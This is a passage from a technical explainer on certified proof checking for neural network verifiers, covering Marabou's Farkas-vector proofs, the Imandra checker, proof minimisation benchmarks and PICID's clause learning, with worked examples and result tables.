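| Imandra with lists | yes | 311 to 2,210 s |
| Imandra with lists | no | 58 to 425 s |
| Imandra with sparse vectors | yes | 1,639 to 12,276 s |
| Imandra with sparse vectors | no | 11 to 50 s |

With lists and all lemmas checked, Imandra was about 150 times slower than C++. Checking the lemmas took roughly four fifths of that time. Skipping those checks makes the checker much faster, but it then accepts every derived bound without checking it. In the running example, an unchecked lemma f2 ≤ 0 is enough to refute the query, so a false lemma could lead the checker to accept a proof of UNSAT for a query that is SAT. If the lemmas are not checked, acceptance means only that the query is UNSAT if all the lemmas are true.

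Sparse vectors were faster without lemmas and slower with them. Desmartin and colleagues nevertheless focused on lists for the correctness proof, because they could use facts about lists already proved in Imandra.

### What Desmartin and colleagues proved

By 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues had completed a machine-checked correctness proof for the whole tree, which they presented in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They proved that if their function *check_tree* returns true, no assignment satisfies the tableau, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together. The theorem covers splits and leaf vectors, but not lemmas.

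Desmartin and colleagues first had to restate the Farkas lemma, because the existing proofs of its matrix form in a proof assistant depend on large matrix libraries. They instead described the constraints as a list of linear polynomials, some equal to 0 and some at least 0. This form worked better because Imandra is good at proving facts about lists automatically by induction.

In this form, a certificate is the longer combination from the second section, which has explicit multipliers for the bounds. The checker calculates those multipliers from w.

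Desmartin and colleagues proved only the direction of the lemma that a checker needs, that a certificate and a solution cannot both exist. Their Imandra proof takes just under 200 lines.

Three more steps lead from this lemma to the theorem about the tree:

- **From polynomials back to the tableau.** If the list of polynomials has no solution, neither do the equations and bounds it came from. The rows were easy. The bounds took more guidance, because the program builds each bound's polynomial from its position in a list, while the test of whether V lies within the bounds works through the lists recursively.
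- **Splits cover all solutions.** Any V that satisfies the parent's bounds and the ReLU constraint also satisfies the bounds of at least one child. The proof distinguishes b < 0 from b ≥ 0 and then checks the bounds position by position.
- **The induction.** Imandra derived the structure of the induction from the recursive calls in *check_tree*. Desmartin and colleagues had to add proofs that the lists keep their correct lengths and that the splits still match the query as the function moves down the tree.

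The checker also accepts a type of split that isn't tied to a ReLU. It divides a single variable's range at some value k into x ≤ k and x ≥ k. Every number satisfies at least one of the two, so this case is much easier to prove.

Unlike the procedure above, the code overwrites the old bounds with those of the split when it enters a child, instead of keeping whichever is tighter. In the inactive child of the second ReLU, it sets both bounds of f2 to 0, so the query's bound f2 ≥ 0.25 is lost. The contradiction stored as the name f2 would be lost too, but Imandra's leaves always contain a vector. Here (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) establishes a contradiction, since row 3 gives f2 − y ≤ 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Overwriting a tight bound with a looser one can make the checker reject a valid proof, but never accept a false one.

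Desmartin and colleagues implemented the rules for ReLU lemmas in Imandra but left proving them sound to future work. A proof on paper still needs the lemma step of the induction above, which takes only a short argument about the sign of b for each rule. A certified checker needs the same argument for its code, including the code that matches a lemma to a rule. Until that is proved, a user who wants the full guarantee has to turn these lemmas off in Marabou, which can make the tree much larger. Desmartin and colleagues describe the lemmas as key to scaling to larger queries.

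The user still has to trust Imandra's prover, the code that reads the proof file, the compiler and the hardware. The theorem also takes the query as given, so it doesn't establish that the query describes the right network and property. Desmartin and colleagues plan to address that with a certified translation from a specification language called Vehicle. Another verifier writes its proofs in a standard format, so that existing checkers such as Carcara can read them.

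### What the guarantee costs

For the 2025 evaluation, Desmartin and colleagues used a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and robot controllers with 32, with Marabou's ReLU lemmas turned off. Marabou produced 506 proofs, and they checked the 456 that were smaller than 5 MB. The average times per query were:

| Benchmark | Proofs checked | Solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
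| Collision avoidance | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, but this compares Imandra's checking time with Marabou's solving time. Imandra took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the collision-avoidance proofs and 900 times as long on the others. Both ratios are far above the 2023 ratio of 150, though the proofs were different and contained no lemmas this time. The researchers suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of lists cause most of the slowdown, and expect faster data structures to help considerably.

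For many users, half a minute is a reasonable wait for a certified answer. It's less clear how the checker would perform on a proof of several gigabytes, since the evaluation excluded all 50 proofs of 5 MB or more.

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so exact arithmetic overturned none of the floating-point verdicts. This is mildly reassuring about the C++ checker, but these were small proofs without lemmas, and most of their leaves may have had comfortable margins. Proofs from long searches, where rounding errors can build up further, would be a harder test.

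## How often did the first proofs check, and what did they cost?

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested the first version of these proofs on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, more than twice as many as the largest one in the Imandra evaluation. The average proof had about 13,000 leaves, and this time the checker rejected a few of the proofs.

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers: the distance to a nearby aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

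Isac and colleagues considered such a safety-critical system a prime candidate for proofs. They tested four properties on every network, for a total of 180 queries. The evaluation covers only the 113 queries for which Marabou returned UNSAT.

### How many leaves failed

The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77, or about one in 19,000. The result looks less good when counted by query, because a single bad leaf leaves a gap in the whole proof:

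| Failed leaves in the proof | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 55 | 1 |

So 16 proofs, about one in seven, were incomplete.

One query accounts for 55 of the 77 failures. Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients, which would explain the failures because pivoting on tiny coefficients magnifies rounding errors. In their later work on proof minimisation, they again found a single ACAS Xu query that failed the check or ran out of memory. They consider this consistent with the 2022 result and suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on that query.

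The other 112 proofs had 22 failed leaves in total, or roughly one in 66,000 if the unusual query had a tree of ordinary size. At that rate, a proof with a million leaves would contain about 15 failures. A verifier used on harder queries therefore needs some way to repair its proofs, even if leaves almost never fail.

### A wrong proof or a wrong answer?

A leaf fails when the checker does not find U(w) to be negative for the stored vector w. This can happen even if the leaf has no solution. In the running example, the vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) refutes the leaf where both ReLUs are active. If an error changed the fourth multiplier from 2 to 1, the combined row would be

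−2·x1 + 2·x2 + b1 − f1 − b2 − a1 = 0,

whose left side can be as large as −4 + 2 + 5 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 3. The checker would reject this vector, although the leaf is still UNSAT. Real rounding errors are usually far smaller than this, but they can have the same effect when the margin is tiny, and the floating-point checker may even have rejected some valid vectors.

A failed leaf can also mean that the leaf's linear constraints have a solution the solver missed. If that solution also satisfies all the ReLU constraints, it is a counterexample, and the UNSAT answer for the whole query is false. If it violates a ReLU constraint, the solver should have kept splitting instead of closing the leaf.

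The checker can't tell these cases apart. Isac and colleagues therefore connected it to cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates with exact fractions, and gave cvc5 each of the 77 leaves as a separate query. It found all of them UNSAT in under 20 seconds each, for a total solving time of less than 26 minutes. In their conference slides, they conclude that all of Marabou's answers on the benchmark were correct, including those with incorrect proofs.

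This is good news about Marabou, but it also means the experiment never tested whether a failed leaf would expose a false answer. A later experiment did, on a benchmark of networks for control systems. Isac and colleagues found a query that their newer verifier, PICID, wrongly reported as UNSAT, and the proof had gaps at the leaves where the error could have occurred.

For the 16 repaired queries, a user has to trust cvc5, a large program, as well as the checker. Isac and colleagues suggest using an SMT solver that produces its own proof, which could replace the faulty vector in the tree. An exact linear solver could also compute a new Farkas vector for the leaf without changing the proof format.

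Marabou now tests each vector before writing it into the proof. If a vector fails the test, Marabou marks the leaf for an outside solver, so the user learns about the problem before running the checker.

### Why a leaf is easier than a network

SMT solvers do badly on whole networks. In preliminary experiments for the PICID paper, cvc5 did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

The difference is how many ReLUs still have an open phase. At the root, up to 300 can be open, and the solver has to search through combinations of their phases. At a leaf, as Desmartin and colleagues point out, the linear part alone is UNSAT, so cvc5 doesn't need to choose any more phases. It has a single linear problem with a few hundred equations, which is manageable even with exact fractions.

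At 20 seconds each, doing the same for all 13,000 leaves of an average proof would take about three days, even with Marabou's tree already showing where to split. Without the tree, cvc5 would also have to find good splits itself. Isac and colleagues therefore propose that a fast floating-point verifier do the search and a slower, exact solver handle only the few leaves that cause trouble.

### What recording and checking cost

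Recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Isac and colleagues report that the overhead was relatively small for all queries, so none seem to have slowed down far more than the average.

This is less than one might expect, since updating a bound's vector can take hundreds of times as many multiplications as updating the bound itself. Probably either most updates take far fewer multiplications than that, or the solver spends most of its time on other work, such as pivots.

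Checking took longer than recording. Isac and colleagues write that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that it took 66.5% of the solving time or that it took 66.5% less, which would be 33.5% of the solving time. The second reading seems more likely to me, because the paper's introduction describes checking as "usually considerably faster" than solving. It also fits better with the later experiments on proof minimisation, where the average ACAS Xu query took 266 seconds to solve and the average proof took 66 seconds to check, although the solving average includes SAT queries and Marabou had changed by then.

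For a query that takes 100 seconds without a proof, the user would wait about 106 seconds for the answer and the proof, and then another 34 or 67 seconds for the check. On either reading, the check accounts for most of the extra time, but it can run later or on another computer.

### What the 5.7% leaves out

Marabou has many components that tighten bounds, but a proof-producing version can use only those that also record a justification. By 2022, Isac and colleagues had added this recording to some components, including interval propagation on single rows. They had not yet had time to add it to the rest, so they switched those off for the experiments, except preprocessing, which they left on because it runs before proof recording begins.

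The meaning of the 5.7% therefore depends on whether the baseline also had these components off. Isac and colleagues call the baseline "vanilla Marabou", which could mean the ordinary solver with everything on. But they also say they ran their experiments with the unsupported components off, and they make no exception for the baseline.

The size of the overhead also suggests that the baseline had the same components turned off. A solver with fewer ways to tighten bounds usually has to split more often, so 5.7% would be surprisingly low if it included the time lost to extra splitting as well as the record-keeping. The figure therefore probably measures record-keeping alone.

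A user who normally runs Marabou with all its components would see a different overhead. Let s be the factor by which switching off the unsupported components changes the running time. The overhead is then

1.057·s − 1.

If s is 1, this gives the reported 5.7%. If s is 1.5, the overhead is 59%, and if s is 3, it is 217%. On some easy queries s might be below 1, because bound tightening takes time and does not always save any. Isac and colleagues do not report s, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much speed a user gives up for a proof.

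The average could hide a further loss because it covers only queries that the restricted solver finished. Any query that only the full solver could prove would be missing from it. The restricted solver may have left about 20 queries unfinished. In the PICID evaluation, one configuration found 45 of 180 ACAS Xu queries to be SAT. If the 2022 experiment used the same properties, 45 SAT and 113 UNSAT answers would leave 22 queries unanswered.

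The overhead percentage also depends on the solver's speed. The 2022 version added a tableau row for every active phase, and Marabou's simplex engine later became more than twice as fast by avoiding this. If the total solving time halved and recording took as long as before, the overhead would be about 11%.

### A fairer comparison

Three runs on the same queries would separate these costs:

| Run | Components without proof support | Proof recording |
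|---|---|---|
| A | on | off |
| B | off | off |
| C | off | on |

The difference between B and C is the time added by record-keeping, and the 5.7% probably measures this. The difference between A and C is the total time added by getting a proof from the solver. Checking the proof and repairing failed leaves take additional time.

All three runs should have the same time limit, and the results should include the queries that each run fails to solve. Otherwise, the comparison would leave out queries that only run A can solve, which are the kind where asking for a proof adds the most overhead. The later papers on proof minimisation and PICID do not make this comparison, because both use a version of Marabou that already produces proofs as their baseline.

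The runs should also have the same memory limit, because run C has to store a growing proof as it searches. The 2022 paper reports only running times, but when Isac and colleagues later ran proof-producing Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks with 16 GB of memory, it ran out on 57 of the 180 queries.

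## Why do the proofs grow so large, and what can be removed?

A Marabou proof contains one vector for each leaf and one for each lemma. In the experiment with 16 GB of memory, the 82 ACAS Xu proofs that Marabou completed averaged 302,021 vectors. Each vector has about 605 entries, so at 8 bytes per entry an average proof would take roughly 1.5 GB if the solver stored the zeros too, and less with sparse storage. The average leaves out the queries that ran out of memory, whose proofs were probably larger.

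The number of leaves depends on how often the solver splits. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. On one benchmark whose networks have only 128 ReLUs, Marabou exceeded its 2 GB memory limit on 272 of 1,080 queries.

However, most of the vectors belong to lemmas. The 2022 proofs had about 13,000 leaves each. If the newer proof trees are similar in size, they have about 22 lemmas per leaf.

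### Why the solver stores every lemma

The solver overwrites the vectors for bounds deduced from linear equations, so they don't accumulate, but it must keep a permanent record for each lemma. It has to copy the causing bound's vector immediately, because the next tightening may overwrite it. At that point, it can't yet determine whether any leaf will use the lemma.

In November 2025, Isac and colleagues published a method that removes the unused lemmas afterwards. It is inspired by "lazy proofs" in SMT solving, which include only the lemmas that turn out to be necessary. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the method works backwards from the contradiction to find the lemmas used to derive it.

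### Tracing what a leaf uses

Their first algorithm, dependency analysis, has three steps:

1. Add up the tableau rows with the leaf's multipliers, as the checker would.
2. For each variable left in the sum, look up the bound that the checker would use. If that bound came from a lemma, put the lemma on a list.
3. Mark each lemma on the list as needed, and repeat the analysis with the lemma's own vector.

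The recursion ends at bounds that come from the query or a split. The solver stores each bound's origin with it to make the lookup fast.

Suppose that the solver records three lemmas at the root of the running example:

| Lemma | Causing bound | Derived bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 ≤ 4 | f1 ≤ 4 |
| 2 | b1 ≥ 1 | f1 ≥ 1 |
| 3 | f2 ≥ 0.25 | b2 ≥ 0.25 |

(A Farkas vector could justify the second deduction, but assume that the solver stores it as a lemma.) The vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) now refutes the query without a split, because

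−2·f1 − b2 ≤ −2·1 − 0.25 = −2.25.

Both coefficients are negative, so the checker uses the lower bounds of f1 and b2, which come from lemmas 2 and 3. The calculation never uses lemma 1, which gives an upper bound on f1. The causing bounds of lemmas 2 and 3 follow from the query alone, so the analysis stops there and the solver can delete lemma 1.

The analysis also uses the lemmas' chronological numbers to avoid circular arguments. When it traces lemma 7, it considers only the bounds that were in place before lemma 7, even if the solver has since found tighter ones. The paper's text correctly requires a lemma to depend only on lower-numbered lemmas, but its pseudocode allows numbers "at most" the lemma's own, which would let a lemma depend on itself.

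A lemma holds only at its own node and below, so once the solver has closed every leaf under that node, it can delete the node's lemmas that no analysis has marked. It has to keep lemmas at the root in memory until the search ends, but it can delete unmarked ones deep in the tree much sooner. Another flag ensures that the solver analyses each lemma only once, even if thousands of leaves use it.

Deleting a lemma from the proof doesn't affect the search, since the solver has already used its bound. The user doesn't have to trust the minimisation, because the checker rejects the proof if a lemma it needs has been removed.

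### Dropping lemmas that a leaf can do without

A leaf's sum only has to be negative, and −2.25 is well below zero. The second algorithm uses this margin to drop lemmas that the vector does use. If the checker no longer has a lemma, it falls back on a looser bound, which raises the sum. Isac and colleagues call the size of this effect the lemma's *contribution*. With l_input and u_input for the bounds in the original query, it is

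```
c_j · (u_input(x_j) − u(x_j))      if c_j > 0
|c_j| · (l(x_j) − l_input(x_j))    if c_j < 0
```

(The paper defines contributions with signs and gets the sign for lower bounds wrong, but this does no harm because the algorithm adds up absolute values.)

In the example, the query has f1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ −10. Lemma 2 contributes 2·(1 − 0) = 2, and lemma 3 contributes 1·(0.25 + 10) = 10.25. The algorithm starts with the smallest contribution, so it tries dropping lemma 2 first. This raises the sum to −0.25, which still refutes the query. Dropping lemma 3 as well would raise the sum to 10, so lemma 3 stays. The proof now contains one of the three lemmas.

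Removing the lemmas with the smallest contributions first removes as many as possible from a vector's list. The contributions of all removed lemmas count against the same margin, and no set of k lemmas has a smaller total contribution than the k with the smallest contributions. So if the margin is large enough to remove some set of k lemmas, it is large enough to remove those k.

This guarantee assumes that the checker falls back on the query's bound, although a tighter one may be available. For example, if the solver derives b2 ≥ 0.25 after a split has set b2 ≥ 0, dropping the lemma loosens the bound by only 0.25, but the formula gives 10.25. This overestimate is safe, but the algorithm may keep lemmas that it could have dropped.

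### What happens when the sum reaches zero

Let Δ be the leaf's sum and δ the total contribution of the lemmas already dropped plus the one being considered. The published pseudocode drops the lemma being considered if δ ≤ |Δ|. This test is slightly too loose for a leaf.

Take the active child of the second ReLU, where b2 ≥ 0, and suppose the solver has learned f1 ≥ 1. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives

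−2·f1 − b2 ≤ −2·1 − 0 = −2.

The lemma's contribution is 2, so δ = |Δ| and the algorithm drops the lemma. But with only f1 ≥ 0, the sum can reach 0. This is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the leaf. The test for a leaf should therefore be δ < |Δ|.

The published test is correct for a lemma's own vector, where Δ is the difference between the bound that the vector proves and the causing bound that it must prove. The two bounds may be equal. For instance, with f1 ≥ 1, row 2 proves b2 ≤ −2. If the solver uses this to deduce f2 ≤ 0 and records the causing bound as b2 ≤ 0, the margin is 2. Dropping f1 ≥ 1 uses up the whole margin, but row 2 still proves b2 ≤ 0, as required.

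Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, whose weights are seldom round numbers. Near-ties matter more in practice, because the algorithm uses up the margin that protects a proof from rounding errors. In the example, the margin fell from 2.25 to 0.25, and at another leaf it could fall to 10⁻¹². A floating-point checker can get the sign of a sum this close to zero wrong. Requiring δ ≤ |Δ| − 10⁻⁶ for leaves would prevent both problems and probably keep very few extra lemmas.

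### Looking beyond one vector

The second algorithm minimises the list for each vector separately, which may not give the smallest proof overall. Suppose a leaf has a margin of 1 and uses three lemmas:

| Lemma | Contribution | Further lemmas it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 10 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0 |

The second algorithm drops Q and R, for a total of 0.9, and keeps P and the ten lemmas it depends on. If nothing else in the proof needs those ten lemmas, dropping P instead would remove them too and leave only Q and R.

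The third algorithm therefore counts how many other lemmas each lemma depends on, directly or indirectly, and tries to drop those with the highest counts first. It uses the contributions only to break ties, and it repeats the process until it can't drop anything more. This heuristic doesn't always remove the most lemmas. If other leaves use P's ten lemmas anyway, dropping P removes only P itself, whereas dropping Q and R would have removed two lemmas.

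Both algorithms also avoid trying to remove lemmas that another part of the proof already needs. Isac and colleagues give the example of a vector with a margin of 1 that uses two lemmas, with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. The algorithms can drop either lemma but not both, because the contributions add up to more than the margin. They would normally drop the one with the smaller contribution first, but if that lemma has to stay in the proof anyway, dropping it from this vector's list saves nothing, so it is better to drop the other. The result depends on the order in which the solver closes the leaves, because it has no information about which lemmas later leaves will need.

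### The test on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues ran the three algorithms on six benchmarks, using a single processor for each run:

| Benchmark | Task | Queries | Neurons | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 180 | 300 | 16 GB, 5 h |
| CORA | recognising handwritten digits | 189 | 1,750 | 16 GB, 5 h |
| CERSYVE | safety certificates for control systems | 12 | 65 to 198 | 2 GB, 2.5 h |
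| MaxLeaky | classifying wines | 177 | 112 | 2 GB, 2.5 h |
| Robotics | avoiding obstacles | 2,340 | 32 | 2 GB, 2.5 h |
| SafeNLP | classifying text | 1,080 | 128 | 2 GB, 2.5 h |

The neurons are all ReLUs except in MaxLeaky, which also has leaky ReLUs and max-pooling. The selection includes every competition benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou "reasonably scales", so the results don't cover harder ones.

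The baseline was proof-producing Marabou without minimisation. The average numbers of vectors, for UNSAT queries that every version solved, were:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Dependency analysis | With minimisation | With global minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 11,550 |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 51,493 |
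| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 34,847 |
| Robotics | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 8,027 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 10,063 |

Dependency analysis alone achieves most of the reduction. The largest reduction in these averages is about fivefold, although the paper's conclusion describes the effect of dependency analysis as "an order of magnitude". The global version is hardly ever better than the simpler minimisation, and it is clearly worse on CORA.

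Because the algorithms remove only lemmas, the table also implies that an average ACAS Xu proof has at most 52,890 leaves and that lemmas made up at least 82% of the original vectors. The algorithms removed only 37% of the vectors on MaxLeaky, possibly because leaves make up a larger share of those proofs.

### What minimisation does to the running time

The average times in seconds, with the second algorithm, were:

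| Benchmark | Solving, before | Solving, after | Checking, before | Checking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 266 | 295 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| CORA | 1,278 | 1,583 | 1,633 | 266 |
| CERSYVE | 87.0 | 93.0 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| MaxLeaky | 60.9 | 59.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robotics | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 14.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Solving took up to 24% longer, in addition to the overhead of recording the proof, which was 5.7% in the 2022 experiment. The solving times include SAT queries, for which the solver builds part of a proof and then discards it.

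Minimisation hardly changes the total time needed to solve the ACAS Xu queries and check their proofs. The 82 UNSAT and 39 SAT queries in the averages took about 10.5 hours in total without minimisation and 10.1 hours with it. The main benefits there are smaller proofs and faster checking, which matter most if several people check the same proof.

Minimisation also saves time on CORA, where checking originally took longer than solving. It cut the combined solving and checking time from 2,911 to 1,849 seconds per query. Each CORA vector took about 150 times as long to check as an ACAS Xu vector. This is partly because the CORA network has roughly 570,000 weights, 44 times as many. Denser vectors may explain some of the rest. CORA vectors are also longer, with about 3,500 entries each, so the average CORA proof would take 1.4 GB if stored densely, nearly as much as an ACAS Xu proof with six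 times as many vectors.

Some of the improvement in checking time came from better data structures. Isac and colleagues also ran a version with the new data structures but without the analysis. On ACAS Xu, it produced proofs with the same number of vectors, and checking took 46.6 seconds instead of 66.4. Compared with this version, minimisation reduced checking time by 83%, almost exactly as much as it reduced the number of vectors. The two reductions were also similar on CORA, so there is little need to explain that result with their hypothesis that the remaining vectors are sparser. The hypothesis would be more useful for explaining the result on CERSYVE, where checking time fell by 81% and the number of vectors by only 69%.

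The timings may also be quite noisy. On SafeNLP, the version without the analysis took 32% longer to check than the baseline, although the proofs were the same size.

### More queries within the same memory

The effect on memory is clearest on the 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| Version | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| New data structures only | 39 | 82 | 0 | 59 |
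| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| With minimisation | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| With global minimisation | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

With dependency analysis, no query ran out of memory. The solver answered 28 more queries than before, and another 29 reached the five-hour limit instead. Shorter proofs alone are not enough for those 29, because the search takes too long.

Dependency analysis also solved more of these queries than either minimisation algorithm, even though its proofs are slightly larger. The minimisation algorithms may need extra memory to store their lists of dependencies. The ranking was different on SafeNLP, where the baseline ran out of memory on 272 queries, dependency analysis on 231 and minimisation on 208. It is therefore hard to recommend one version for every network.

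On CORA, memory was rarely a problem, but 81 queries timed out with the baseline and 67 with minimisation. Isac and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to faster checking, which suggests that the five-hour limit covered both solving and checking.

MaxLeaky is the only benchmark where minimisation gave slightly worse results: the baseline found 163 queries to be UNSAT, while the new versions found 160 to 162 and ran out of memory a little more often. Each lemma now needs extra data about its origin, and so few lemmas were removed that the savings don't always make up for it. The averages for this benchmark are also less reliable than the others. According to the paper, they cover 99 UNSAT queries solved by every version, but judging by the numbers of failures, there must have been at least 145.

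### What remains in the proof

The algorithms select which lemmas to keep for each vector but don't change the vector itself. A different vector might not need those lemmas. In the active child of the second ReLU, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) needs the lemma f1 ≥ 1, but (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) refutes the same leaf using only bounds from the query and the split. The proof then has one fewer vector, though the remaining one has more nonzero entries. Isac and colleagues list changing the vectors as future work, along with prioritizing the removal of dense ones.

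Even with better vectors, every leaf needs its own refutation. At 4.8 kB per vector, a minimised ACAS Xu proof would take about 256 MB if stored densely, and some of that is for leaves that no choice of lemmas can remove. Reducing the number of leaves requires a search with fewer splits. The dependency analysis can also help with this, because tracing a contradiction back to its origins shows which splits it depends on.

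## How do the proofs drive clause learning and reach a standard format?

If a contradiction depends on only some of the splits above its leaf, it also rules out every other part of the search tree where those splits hold. PICID, a verifier that Isac and colleagues first posted in March 2025 and revised in 2026, uses this to avoid repeating work. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver (a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a Boolean formula). PICID writes its UNSAT proofs in Alethe, a format that other solvers also use, so users can check them with a program independent of Marabou.

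### Learning from a conflict

PICID gives each ReLU a Boolean variable. We write r1 for "the first ReLU is active" and ¬r1 for "the first ReLU is inactive". Marabou still handles the linear equations and bounds, which get no Boolean variables.

A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. For example, (¬r1 or r2) excludes the case where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. *Conflict-driven clause learning* adds such clauses during the search:

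1. The solver picks a ReLU whose phase is open and guesses a phase. This guess is a *decision*.
2. It works out what follows. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Marabou also tightens bounds, which can fix further phases.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver finds a set of decisions that can't all hold and adds a clause that excludes this combination.
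4. It undoes decisions until the new clause forces a phase, and continues from there. This can take it back several levels at once.

The solver combines clauses by *resolution*. It concludes (A or B) from (A or r) and (B or ¬r), because r is either true or false. If it derives the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true, the query is UNSAT.

In a network with n ReLUs, a clause of k literals excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ phase combinations, because it fixes k phases and leaves the others free. Suppose a leaf in the search on an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, lies below 30 decisions. A clause listing all 30 excludes 2²⁷⁰ combinations. If only five of the decisions matter, a clause listing just those five excludes 2²⁹⁵, about 34 million times as many.

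The long clause would be useless for the rest of a tree search, because it excludes only the part of the tree that the solver has just finished. A clause helps only if it leaves out some of the decisions.

### Reading a clause off a Farkas vector

Some earlier verifiers shortened their clauses by solving the linear problem again with fewer constraints. PICID instead uses the dependency analysis from the previous section, which already finds the origin of each bound in a leaf's proof:

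- A bound from the query adds nothing to the clause.
- If a bound comes from a decision, the negation of that decision goes into the clause.
- If a bound comes from a lemma, PICID repeats the analysis with the lemma's own vector and adds the literals it finds there.

PICID also minimises the lemmas, so a lemma that the leaf does not need adds no literals. It stores the clause for each lemma to avoid analysing the same lemma twice.

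In the running example, suppose the solver makes the first ReLU active and then the second. As an earlier section showed, the vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) refutes this leaf. The refutation uses bounds on x1, x2 and a1 from the query, and only b2 ≥ 0 comes from a decision. The clause is therefore (¬r2), although the leaf lies below two decisions. The solver returns to the root and makes the second ReLU inactive. This gives f2 ≤ 0, which contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25, so the solver learns the clause (r2). Resolving the two clauses gives the empty clause. The solver never has to visit the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, so the proof has two leaves instead of three.

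Sometimes the decisions are visible only through lemmas. An earlier section had a network that computes y = |x1| + |x2| as p1 + n1 + p2 + n2, with a query for y ≥ 2.5. When p1 is active, the leaf's contradiction is

p1 + n1 + p2 + n2 − y ≤ 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5.

None of these bounds comes directly from the decision, but n2 ≤ 0 depends on it indirectly. The lemma for n2 ≤ 0 needs x2 ≥ 0.5, which needs n1 ≤ 0. The lemma for n1 ≤ 0 needs x1 ≥ 0, which the decision added. The analysis follows this chain and returns the clause "p1 is inactive".

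The clause is correct because the leaf's vector and the lemmas that support it depend only on the query and the decisions that the clause negates. The same vectors therefore refute any subquery where those decisions hold, whatever other decisions the solver has made.

This argument depends on the auxiliary variables. In the 2022 format, making a ReLU active added the row f = b, so a vector could depend on a decision through that row without using any of the decision's bounds. An analysis based only on bounds would miss this dependence and could learn a false clause.

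The clauses are sometimes longer than necessary because the published algorithm adds a literal for every decision bound in the sum and minimises only the lemmas. For example, if a leaf's sum is at most −3 and one decision bound contributes 1, the leaf would still be contradictory without that decision, but the decision's literal stays in the clause.

### How the two solvers work together

PICID connects CaDiCaL and Marabou through IPASIR-UP, a general interface for attaching other solvers to a SAT solver. As far as Isac and colleagues know, no other network verifier had used it. CaDiCaL notifies Marabou whenever it assigns a phase, starts a new decision level or backtracks, and Marabou updates or restores its bounds to match. When CaDiCaL has to make a decision, PICID scores the unassigned phases by combining Marabou's heuristic with VSIDS, a standard SAT heuristic that favours variables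 involved in recent conflicts.

Marabou can also deduce phases. In the |x1| + |x2| network, once p1 is active, the input of n1 is −x1 ≤ 0, so n1 must be inactive. CaDiCaL may later need a *reason clause* to explain this deduction. PICID runs the same analysis on the lemma that fixed the phase and returns "p1 is inactive or n1 is inactive".

If CaDiCaL assigns every phase without a conflict, Marabou has one linear problem left to solve. It finds either a solution, which contains a counterexample, or a contradiction, in which case the search continues.

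### Two leaves and an empty clause

The paper's example has three inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and an output o, and the query requires o ≤ −2. Its tableau is

```
row 1:   i1 − i2 − b1   = 0
row 2:   2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
row 3:   f2 − f1 − o    = 0
row 4:   f1 − b1 − a1   = 0
row 5:   f2 − b2 − a2   = 0
```

Suppose the solver makes the first ReLU active, which adds a1 ≤ 0. The vector (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) gives

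```
 1 · row 1:   i1 − i2 − b1
−1 · row 2:   −2·i2 − i3 + b2
−1 · row 3:   −f2 + f1 + o
−1 · row 4:   −f1 + b1 + a1
 1 · row 5:   f2 − b2 − a2
              ------------------------------
sum:          i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o
```

The sum is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, so it can't be 0. Only the bound a1 ≤ 0 comes from a decision, so the clause is (¬r1).

This clause makes the first ReLU inactive, which adds f1 ≤ 0. Now the vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) is enough:

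−f2 + f1 + o ≤ −0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

The bounds f2 ≥ 0 and o ≤ −2 come from the query, and f1 ≤ 0 comes from the inactive phase, so the clause is (r1). Resolving it with (¬r1) gives the empty clause.

### The query and the ReLUs in Alethe

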